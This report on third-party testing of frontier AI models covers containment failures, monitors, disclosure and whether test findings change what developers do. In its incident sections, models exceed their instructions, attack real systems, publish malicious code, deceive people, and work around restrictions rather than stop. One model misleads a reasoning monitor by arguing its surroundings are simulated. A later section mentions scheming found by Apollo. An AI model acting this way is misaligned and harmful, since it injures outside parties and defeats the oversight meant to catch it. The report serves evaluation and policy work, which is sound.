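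Järviniemi and colleagues ran all of these experiments in simulation, which was the responsible choice but made some results hard to interpret. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier Anthropic models, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated. That seems right, but it doesn't help testers interpret good behaviour from a model that suspects a test.

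AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR does not appear to have published that review by early December.

### Anthropic's incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began to review 141,006 of its evaluation runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three occurred in environments built by Irregular, an outside partner. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

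A fourth incident, which the first search had missed, turned up in August while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | Internet access | What happened | How long before the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | Broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to end its task | About seven months |
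| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Open by mistake | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Up to about three months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Up to about three months |
| Internal research model | Open by mistake | Broke into one company's application, then stopped on realising it was real | Up to about three months |
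| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Open on purpose | Tried to deceive real people and spread malicious code | Three days |

AISI knowingly took the greater risk, but it also found out far sooner. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the intrusions on their own, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A tester who reads a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly miss something that rare. A developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect it to happen several times. (The rate where the internet really was open must be higher, but Anthropic did not give a count of those runs.)

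In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had said that its targets were simulated. By September it had changed its mind. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. In a simulated copy of one scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

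The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, were less serious but in one way more worrying. For instance, nobody had asked the model that filed the State Department visa applications to attack anything. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

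That precaution doesn't cover other companies' tests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff. The agents came from an outside evaluation of how models behave, involving the company Trajectory Labs. They did not access any private data.

### New rules for dangerous tests

AISI promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk tests, and it had made them by 1 October with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. A monitor watches each run and can flag or block actions outside the task. Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that the intended solution works.

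Anthropic set similar rules for everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cyber tests should by default run with no connection except to the model itself. Before starting, testers should have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also state in every prompt what is off limits, and phrase it as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which is still clear if somebody has misconfigured the network. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may lead the model to doubt that anything it finds is real.

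These rules are sensible, but they give the developer a say in how outsiders test its product. A tester who needs internet access must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that exceeds the test's limits. Tighter limits may lower a model's measured ability, so a common standard that no developer controls would be better, particularly for a government institute.

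The rule that every challenge must be solvable is also hard to apply to the most realistic tests. Some networks, such as Zero Energy, have no planted route, so testers can't be certain that a solution exists until somebody finds one. An agent that can't find a solution is more likely to look for one outside the network.

### How well can a monitor watch a test?

Anthropic's new live monitor checks each action before it runs. If the model seems to be trying to escape, or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents.

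Another kind of monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor accepted the model's persuasive argument that its surroundings were simulated. AISI's July alarm did not have this weakness because it responded to network traffic, which looks the same whatever the model's reasoning. Testers are therefore safer monitoring both reasoning and network traffic, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do.

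False alarms are a problem for the measurement itself. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions in a run, and a monitor wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that the run reaches its end is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

The monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one in 20,000 actions if 95% of harmless runs are to finish. If testers count the interrupted runs as failures, they will underestimate what the model can do. If they have someone check each alarm and resume the run, they need staff available for the whole run, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

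### What testers lose by closing the internet

How much isolation weakens a test depends on what the testers want to learn. In a test of whether a model *can* break into a network, isolation mainly limits the tools available to it. Testers can install the tools they expect an attacker to use, or allow downloads from a short list of sites, but a good attacker may choose something else. A failure under these conditions is even weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

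Simulation makes a test of whether a model *would* attack someone unasked less reliable than a test of whether it can, because simulated people and websites give the newest models more clues that they are being tested than an open connection does. AISI still learned something from simulations, reporting on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models. It is much harder to tell whether the model would do so on the live internet, and AISI can't responsibly let it try in order to find out.

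A closed environment isn't perfectly safe either. OpenAI's models broke out of one, and a sandbox can also leak information to the agent inside it. In April AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research history.

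### The effect on pace

AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were suspended for about nine weeks. That is longer than the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, or between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so a model could have been released and replaced before AISI could run those tests on it. The pause also overlapped with the White House's request that companies keep new models from AISI. In the last week of September, AISI would have had trouble running those tests on the new models even if the companies had handed them over.

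Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for less than six weeks. It also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, which slightly slowed the development of its own models while testing caught up. AISI can't slow development this way, because developers carry on when a government institute stops testing.

Testers can recover some of what was lost. On 2 December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported AISI's Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra results came two months after AISI published its simulated tests of that model. The pause may explain part of that delay, and building and checking a new network may explain the rest.

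Reviewing old records also takes time. By early August, AISI had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

### Did testing work?

AISI wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and there is a good case for that view. Anthropic's own pre-release checks had not revealed that Mythos 5 could behave so badly. Outside testing provided evidence from the live internet, which a simulation can't fully replace. Both organisations now test for the behaviour directly. If a customer's agent had done the same first, the public might have learned much less about it.

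But AISI found this behaviour by accident, through an alarm on outgoing traffic in a test meant to measure hacking ability. The maintainer had not agreed to take part. The Record reported that the disclosures had unsettled policymakers and raised questions about who is liable and whether the industry's containment is adequate. Those questions are especially awkward for a government body, which would expect a company to answer them.

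The explanation that test beds had fallen behind fits the evidence better. AISI was still using a rule about internet access that it had made for weaker models. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its security and then admitted that the work had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". Most of the remedies were ordinary, such as clear instructions, a closed network and somebody watching. A monitor that blocked the agent's first attempt to deceive the maintainer would still have recorded it, so AISI could have learned most of what it learned without involving the maintainer.

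AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Meeting that standard takes repeated work, because a sandbox that contained one model may not contain the next. Anthropic would ideally like testers to spend a long time trying to break out of the sandbox before they begin an evaluation. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, AISI had three working days for all of its testing.

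## How could the findings be made public?

When a model goes on sale, a test bed could publish most of what it has learned without giving attackers much help. It needs to withhold the test questions it still uses, working methods of attack and some of the developer's commercial details. Governments have not decided what to publish on this basis. In the United States, how much the public can read about a model depends largely on whether a Chinese or an American company built it.

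### What a test bed learns, and who needs it

An evaluation produces at least five kinds of finding, and few readers need all of them.

| Finding | Example | Who needs it most | Main reason to hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of the test | Ten working days with an early version, safeguards off | Anyone who reads the score | Hardly any once the model is on sale |
| Scores | Six successes in 20 attempts | Buyers, researchers, other governments | They can show attackers which model to choose |
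| Methods | How testers built the tasks and marked the runs | Researchers and other test beds | Developers could train on the tasks |
| Open faults | A filter misses requests spread over several conversations | The developer at once, users soon after | Attackers may act before the repair |
| Attack details | The exact wording that gets past the filter | The developer and a few defenders | Anyone could copy them |

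The developer needs the most detail, though not the test questions. An ordinary user mainly needs to know quickly whether the product has a known fault and what to avoid until the developer fixes it. A hospital buying the same product needs scores on work like its own, and enough about the test conditions to judge whether the scores still apply. A private hospital has to rely on what is public, but federal agencies may get such results privately. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluations when agencies buy AI through a government service called USAi.

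Test conditions are the easiest findings to publish, but they are often missing. For example, METR didn't disclose how long it had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the public doesn't know what AISI's testers could see of Claude Opus 4.6.

### What AISI and the developers publish

AISI said in February 2024 that it would publish selected results but keep details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could manipulate the tests. That May it reported on five models under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It has since become more open and has published evaluations of named models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra. Its trends report combines results from more than 30 systems. AISI has also published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and it shares findings with allied governments.

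These formats suit different readers. A minister can learn from the trends report how fast hacking ability is growing, but a company can't use it to choose a product. A journal article lets other researchers check the method, but it usually appears long after the tested models have been replaced. The named evaluations are the most useful to buyers and defenders. AISI can be frank, as it was about its own July incident, but it decides which evaluations to publish, and outsiders can't tell how many it has kept back or why.

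Developers publish faster, normally releasing a system card on the same day as the model, with a summary of what outside testers did. But the developer decides how much space to give the testers and sometimes has a say in the wording, as Anthropic did with METR's summary for Mythos 5.1. Readers also can't tell from the card which testers the developer didn't invite.

### The halted American reports

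On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing and share its results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

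The objections came from both parties. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". As an example, he cited CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

CAISI was publishing again within six weeks, but about Chinese models. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on an open-weight model, is dated 8 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and an item on GLM-5.3 came after that. The most recent report devoted to an American model on NIST's list of the center's news is a joint pre-release test with the British institute, from late 2024. The later reports use American models as the standard for measuring the Chinese ones.

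The June instruction may have changed less than the headlines suggested. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May, and the public had seen only a handful of them before the halt.

Fear of helping attackers doesn't explain this pattern well. Criminals can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so a report on its hacking ability is more useful to them than a report on an American model that they can use only through the developer's filters. The halt also couldn't keep Mythos's abilities secret, because AISI had described them in April. It seems more likely that American developers, who supply their models voluntarily, expect discretion, while the administration wants to show how far China is behind. Digital Watch, for example, reported one such result under the headline *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. No official has confirmed this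 explanation, though.

Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. The White House's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish, where appropriate, how closely these models follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. An earlier CAISI evaluation found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings, and asked why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. The security argument for the halt does not apply to censorship rates, which are of no use to hackers.

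CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Khanna noted that one head lasted four days in April and that the next resigned in July after three months. The center has since been renamed CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists leading "unclassified evaluations" among its duties, but not publishing them. In November, the Associated Press reported in *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That would not necessarily change any result, but it gives readers reason to wonder whether the center would publish one that embarrassed the White House.

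### The unpublished framework

The administration has kept both the rules and the results of its testing programme secret. On 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the new framework for testing models before release. Officials went over the framework that day with invited companies only. The June order classifies the benchmark but leaves officials free to publish the framework.

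This gives the invited companies a commercial advantage, because a small developer can't prepare for a review whose rules it has never read. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explained that the group supports rigorous testing but objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them early, without legislation or outside oversight. The government produced 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework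 has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

In its latest known response, a letter of 30 October, the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that matched a narrower version of the request, and it withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it on the grounds of national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege that covers officials' deliberations and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

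The government's list of what it withheld includes 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The list therefore shows that officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact threshold on the classified benchmark could tune a model to score just below it, and spies could use a list of trusted partners to choose targets for theft. Neither risk justifies hiding how long a review lasts, what confidentiality the government promises or what kind of organisation can become a partner.

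On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners without publishing the list of names. NIST would base the criteria on what an organisation does and consult the security agencies before publishing them. A water company, for example, could then see whether it qualified. Federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would assess the models, and officials with security clearance would keep the final decision. Federal agencies already approve cloud-computing services in roughly this way.

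The research centers don't depend on AI developers for money, and they could catch mistakes that the National Security Agency missed in its own standard. But they do depend on the government, and their staff would work on classified material. This half of the proposal would make the assessments more reliable, but the public wouldn't learn much more about them.

Requests for documents are a poor substitute for planned publication. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall notes that simple requests to the Education Department took 171 days on average. At its recent pace of one model every 26 days, Anthropic would release six more models in that time.

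### What California requires

California's SB 53 makes developers responsible for publishing. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services separate summaries of the risks from internal use, which the office keeps confidential.

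A company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. If it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

SB 53 is more demanding than British or federal American law, but a developer can comply and still tell readers little about outside testing. The law doesn't require an outside test. If there was one, the developer doesn't have to say how long it lasted, which version was tested or what state the safeguards were in. A new filter or set of instructions would probably not count as a substantial modification, so the developer's report can go out of date while the product is still on sale.

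In *Trust but Verify*, their report on the law, Scott Singer and colleagues point out that California still has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. The state could make the release reports far more useful by asking for a few standard facts about each outside test.

### Publishing without arming attackers

Scores can help attackers even when testers hold back the methods. AISI's cost figures for simulated attacks, for instance, show which model gives an attacker the cheapest attempts. But a criminal could learn this in an afternoon by trying the models, while the manager of a water plant is unlikely to run such a test. For models already on sale, defenders probably learn more than attackers do from published scores.

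Attackers can't use an unreleased model, so publishing its score gives them no immediate help. But a striking score might encourage someone to steal the model's parameters, which is a reason to wait until release day to publish it.

Attack details need a longer delay, and software companies have a well-tested way to arrange it, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and both keep quiet until the maker has had time to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. In July 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, but not how the flaw works. This tells users early that there is a problem while giving attackers very little help.

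AI testers have used coordinated disclosure too. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them before describing them publicly. But the practice needs some changes for AI. Developers release successors to many models within ninety days, so the public could learn about a fault only after most users had moved on. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards may also work on another's, so the finder may have to warn several developers at once. Nobody can recall an open-weight model for repair, so the delay only gives defenders time to prepare, and testers should base its length on how quickly defenders can act.

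### Keeping the questions secret

Testers can keep models from learning the answers in training by publishing scores without the tasks, as AISI does with its simulated networks and NIST plans to do in its test bed for unpublished data. But then outsiders can't find faults in the tasks. For example, nobody could have spotted the misnamed file in the 2025 joint exercise from the scores alone.

A test bed can reduce that drawback by letting a second institute inspect the secret tasks and by publishing a few examples that it will never use again. It can also release whole tests once they are no longer useful for comparing the best models. The Last Ones is a candidate because it has reached that point. If AISI released it, other researchers could check several years of its results. However, AISI would lose its main way of comparing new models with old ones, and criminals could use the test for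 practice.

### Trade secrets and the fear of losing access

A description of a model's training data or filters may reveal a lot about how the company built it, while a score on a hacking test reveals little. Testers and developers could therefore agree in advance on a short list of things the developer may remove and a deadline for removing them, and mark each removal with its reason. METR's agreement with Anthropic about redactions included some of these terms.

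Testers can also address developers' worries by publishing results without naming the models, as both AISI and the international network have done. Companies may accept tests more readily when a poor score won't embarrass them. But buyers learn nothing about any particular product, and researchers find it harder to resolve errors. For example, outsiders couldn't easily clear up the mix-up between two unnamed models in the report on the joint exercise.

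Many testers would gain most from the right to publish without the developer's consent. Without that right, findings can go unpublished for years, as has happened in medicine. In 1990 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, finished a study for the maker of a thyroid drug and found that cheaper versions worked just as well. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish, and the study did not appear until 1997.

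University groups that test AI products through ordinary accounts already publish without asking developers for permission. METR had nearly as much freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report*, though its wish to stay on good terms with developers still influenced the text. AISI and CAISI face the same difficulty, since a developer that dislikes a report can decline to give them its next model.

No contract fully removes that threat while access stays voluntary. The threat would be weaker if all the main testers insisted on the same terms, because a developer could then avoid an honest report only by giving up outside testing altogether, which few would want to explain to their customers. A legal duty to give access, like the EU's, addresses the threat more directly.

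### A register of every test begun

Even honest reports mislead when somebody chooses which ones to publish. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and a developer invites five independent teams, each with a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one team finds nothing is

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%.

A developer that could publish whichever report it liked would almost always have a reassuring one, and every word of it could be true.

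Medical researchers addressed this problem with public registers, where they record a trial before they know its result. A test bed could likewise register the model, the subject of the test and the start date before the first run, then add the result or a reason for stopping. Readers who saw that five tests had begun and only one had been published would know to ask about the other four. Such a rule would have prevented METR from offering companies a "silent exit" from its risk report.

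Developers would object that a register reveals their unreleased products. The test bed could keep an entry sealed until the product's release and publish only its hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the test bed published the entry, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had rewritten the plan after seeing the results.

A register also needs enforcement. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many drug trials to register them and report the results. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Even so, the register allowed them to count the missing results. No government AI test bed is known to keep such a register. Arena could have tried something similar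 by publishing every variant's score, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

### Proving that a test took place

A reader of a published score has to trust that testers ran the stated test on the stated model. Special hardware could replace some of that trust. The developer loads the model and the tester loads the questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither of them can look inside. The enclave computes a hash (a short identifying code) of the model and another of the test, then runs the test. It puts both hashes and the score in a statement, which it signs with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature, and neither party has to show the other its model or questions.

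In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. A frontier model that runs on many chips and works for hours with outside tools is much harder to seal in this way. NIST has announced a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analysing data its owners keep private. This is an early step, and no government has yet published a test result for a frontier model with such a proof attached.

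The technique could be particularly useful for deployed systems. If a company ran its public service on similar hardware and included the instructions and filters in the hash, customers could check whether they were getting the version that the testers saw. A change like the one xAI made to Grok's instructions in July 2025 would have produced a new hash immediately, though it would not have revealed what had changed. The proof also can't show that the test was any good, because an enclave will certify a score even if the task is broken.

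### One result at four levels of disclosure

Suppose a test bed has ten working days to test Larch 3, an invented model, before its release. The model takes over a simulated water company's network in six of 20 attempts with safeguards off, and in none of 20 with them on. Then a tester discovers that the filter misses requests spread over several conversations, and the model succeeds in five of 20 attempts when requests are spread this way. In two of its successful runs, the model uses a previously unknown flaw in a real make of router.

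**The full report** goes to officials with security clearance. It contains the transcripts, the design of the network, the wording of the trick, the router flaw and whatever the developer disclosed about its filters. They need this much detail to decide whether to warn water companies before the model comes out.

**Confidential extracts** go to those who can fix a problem or repeat the test. The developer gets the trick and the transcripts that show it working, but no copy of the simulated network, because it could train its next model on that copy. The router's manufacturer is told about the flaw and doesn't need to know anything about Larch 3. Allied institutes get the network and the scores so they can rerun the test, but they get the details of the filters only if the developer agrees.

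**The public technical report** is for researchers and large buyers. It describes the kind of network, the number of attempts, the computing limit and how testers scored the runs. It gives the scores and their uncertainty. Six successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 54%, and no successes in 20 with a rate as high as 14%. The report discloses that a tester got past the filter, how long that took and whether the developer has fixed the filter, but not the method. It omits the router flaw until the manufacturer has issued a patch.

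**The public notice** is a single paragraph for everyone else:

> From 8 to 19 March 2027, testers examined how well the 5 March version of Larch 3 could break into computer networks. They could send it prompts and read its reasoning but could not examine its inner workings. With safeguards off, it took over an undefended simulated network in 6 of 20 attempts. With safeguards on, it succeeded in none of 20, but testers found a way past the safeguards. The developer says it has fixed this, but the testers have not checked the fix. They did not test the version now on sale, attacks on defended networks, or biological and chemical risks. The developer saw this notice before publication but could not change it.

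Without the details about safeguards, one newspaper could accurately report that Larch 3 hacked a water company in 30% of attempts, and another that it failed every time.

CAISI has already published one result at two of these levels. Its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 has appendices on method, and a short summary dated 17 July gives the main findings and refers readers to those appendices. The summary also includes the most important caution for a general reader, that people who run the model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however well the safeguards did in the test.

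### What a public notice has to contain

A notice can be very short and still be useful if it gives

- the exact version tested, and whether it is the one on sale
- the dates of the test
- what access the testers had
- whether the safeguards were on, off or both
- what the testers did not test, including anything they planned and dropped.

Any published score should come with the number of attempts made and a statement of whether the developer could change the report's text. Testers have this information by the time they finish, and publishing it would not help an attacker much.

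The July notice on Kimi K3 meets this standard fairly well. NIST disclosed that the American models had their safeguards disabled, that the simulated network had no defenders, and that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark. It explained that the way the model was hosted had limited the choice of tests, but it did not list the tests left out or give dates for the testing.

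Those gaps matter less than the notice's timing. AISI and CAISI published it a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before the planned release of its parameters, when defenders could still use the warning. NIST updated the page on 12 August. The developer of the earlier GLM-5.2 released its parameters at launch, and the public summary took a month.

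## Do the findings change what developers do?

Developers often fix faults that outside testers report, in at least one case within a day. But there is no clear public case of a developer delaying or cancelling a frontier model because an outside test went badly. OpenAI did cancel one in September 2026, but it based that decision on its own tests.

### What the Belfer Center counted

The most systematic evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center that Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or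 developer and described a possible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Using those standards is sensible because a company can't easily dismiss a danger that its own framework describes.

Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the team looked for a specific, proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

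The public record shows an adequate, credited response to 25 findings, or 14%, but not what happened with the rest. The true share could be far higher, because a company may fix a fault without announcing it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, or announce the fix without crediting the tester. A company may also credit a tester for a change it was going to make anyway.

The sample also depends on what testers publish. If AISI or CAISI reported a fault privately and nobody wrote it up, the fault isn't among the 1,120 findings. An academic paper may also come out after the company has replaced the model, when there is little left to repair. The count is therefore probably a better guide to how companies respond to published criticism than to how they respond to a partner's private report.

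There is little evidence that governments acted on the findings either. The Belfer Center team found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. It compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. That seems likely. At the least, if companies had to answer each finding, a failure to answer would be informative, which it isn't now.

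### Repairs after government tests

The best-documented repairs are from 2025. On 12 September that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with AISI and CAISI.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and later tested the released product by attacking it. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security faults, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI first thought the faults were useless to attackers and changed its mind only after further analysis, so a tester with three days might have dismissed them as harmless.

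AISI's work with OpenAI was longer, running from May 2025 through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It covered both products' safeguards against biological misuse. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two met roughly every week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining the filters. OpenAI didn't publish how many reports led to each kind of fix, or how long the fixes took.

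OpenAI reported that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. This is better evidence than a count of fixes because it describes how hard the repaired system was to attack.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* describes 16 outside researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety who submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and its engineers used the findings to write fixes before launch.

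Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with daily contact at critical times. Government testers found faults in Anthropic's filters before and after it released the models. Anthropic patched some of these faults individually, but in one case it restructured its safeguards to cover a whole class of attacks instead of one example. This took more work than a patch and is probably the strongest documented effect of government testing on a product. Anthropic did not say how long the repairs took.

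Developers wrote both accounts, and they had an incentive to choose flattering examples. When AISI announced the accounts, it referred readers to the companies' websites for details. The accounts are still credible on the main point, because the two institutes could have objected to a false description of their work.

Private testers can also get faults fixed. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Radware, a security company, had found a flaw in OpenAI's Deep Research tool that could have exposed data from users' Gmail accounts. OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the flaw on 3 September, about two weeks before the story appeared.

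In another case, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build a safeguard, a filter to detect nuclear misuse. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the filter already runs on real Claude conversations. A private tester would have struggled to replace the agency, since much of the knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous nuclear question is secret.

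### Did AISI find "dozens of vulnerabilities"?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that AISI had identified dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating frontier models before release. They linked the claim to the annual report of the science department (DSIT) for 2025 to 2026. But DSIT (2026), in its review of the year, credits AISI with testing more than 30 advanced models, securing access agreements and publishing a trends report, and does not give a number of vulnerabilities.

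A better source for the claim is AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), who wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), junior minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers had addressed before release.

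The number is plausible, because OpenAI alone acknowledged more than a dozen reports. But nobody has published a list, so outsiders can't tell how serious the faults were, whether two reports described the same weakness, or how many faults the developers fixed. The faults also may not all have been found "before release", because the work with both companies continued after their models went on sale.

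AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. AISI needed about 40 times as much effort to break the safeguards of the later one. It is unknown how much of this improvement was due to AISI's findings, since developers also test their own filters and learn from real attacks.

### Has an outside test stopped a release?

The UK government said in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that the institute's findings inform companies' decisions about deployment, but it named no release that a company had held back.

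The closest public case involves Apollo Research. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had found high rates of scheming and deception in an early version and had advised against deploying it. Anthropic did not release that version. It trained the model further and released it after its own tests found such behaviour to be much rarer and milder. But the version Apollo tested was unfinished anyway, Anthropic's own early tests had produced similar findings, and Anthropic alone decided that the final version was good enough.

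Testing has also led developers to strengthen safeguards. *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the trade body techUK, describes how three major companies released models with stronger safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. All the models still went on sale, and it is unclear how much of this testing outsiders did.

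Two restrictions from 2026 don't show that test findings lead to restrictions. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners before officials had any test result, and no published result explains why the government reportedly stopped Anthropic from releasing models to foreigners. Some of the 25 responses in the Belfer Center study could be restrictions that followed a finding, since the study's definition of a response includes them.

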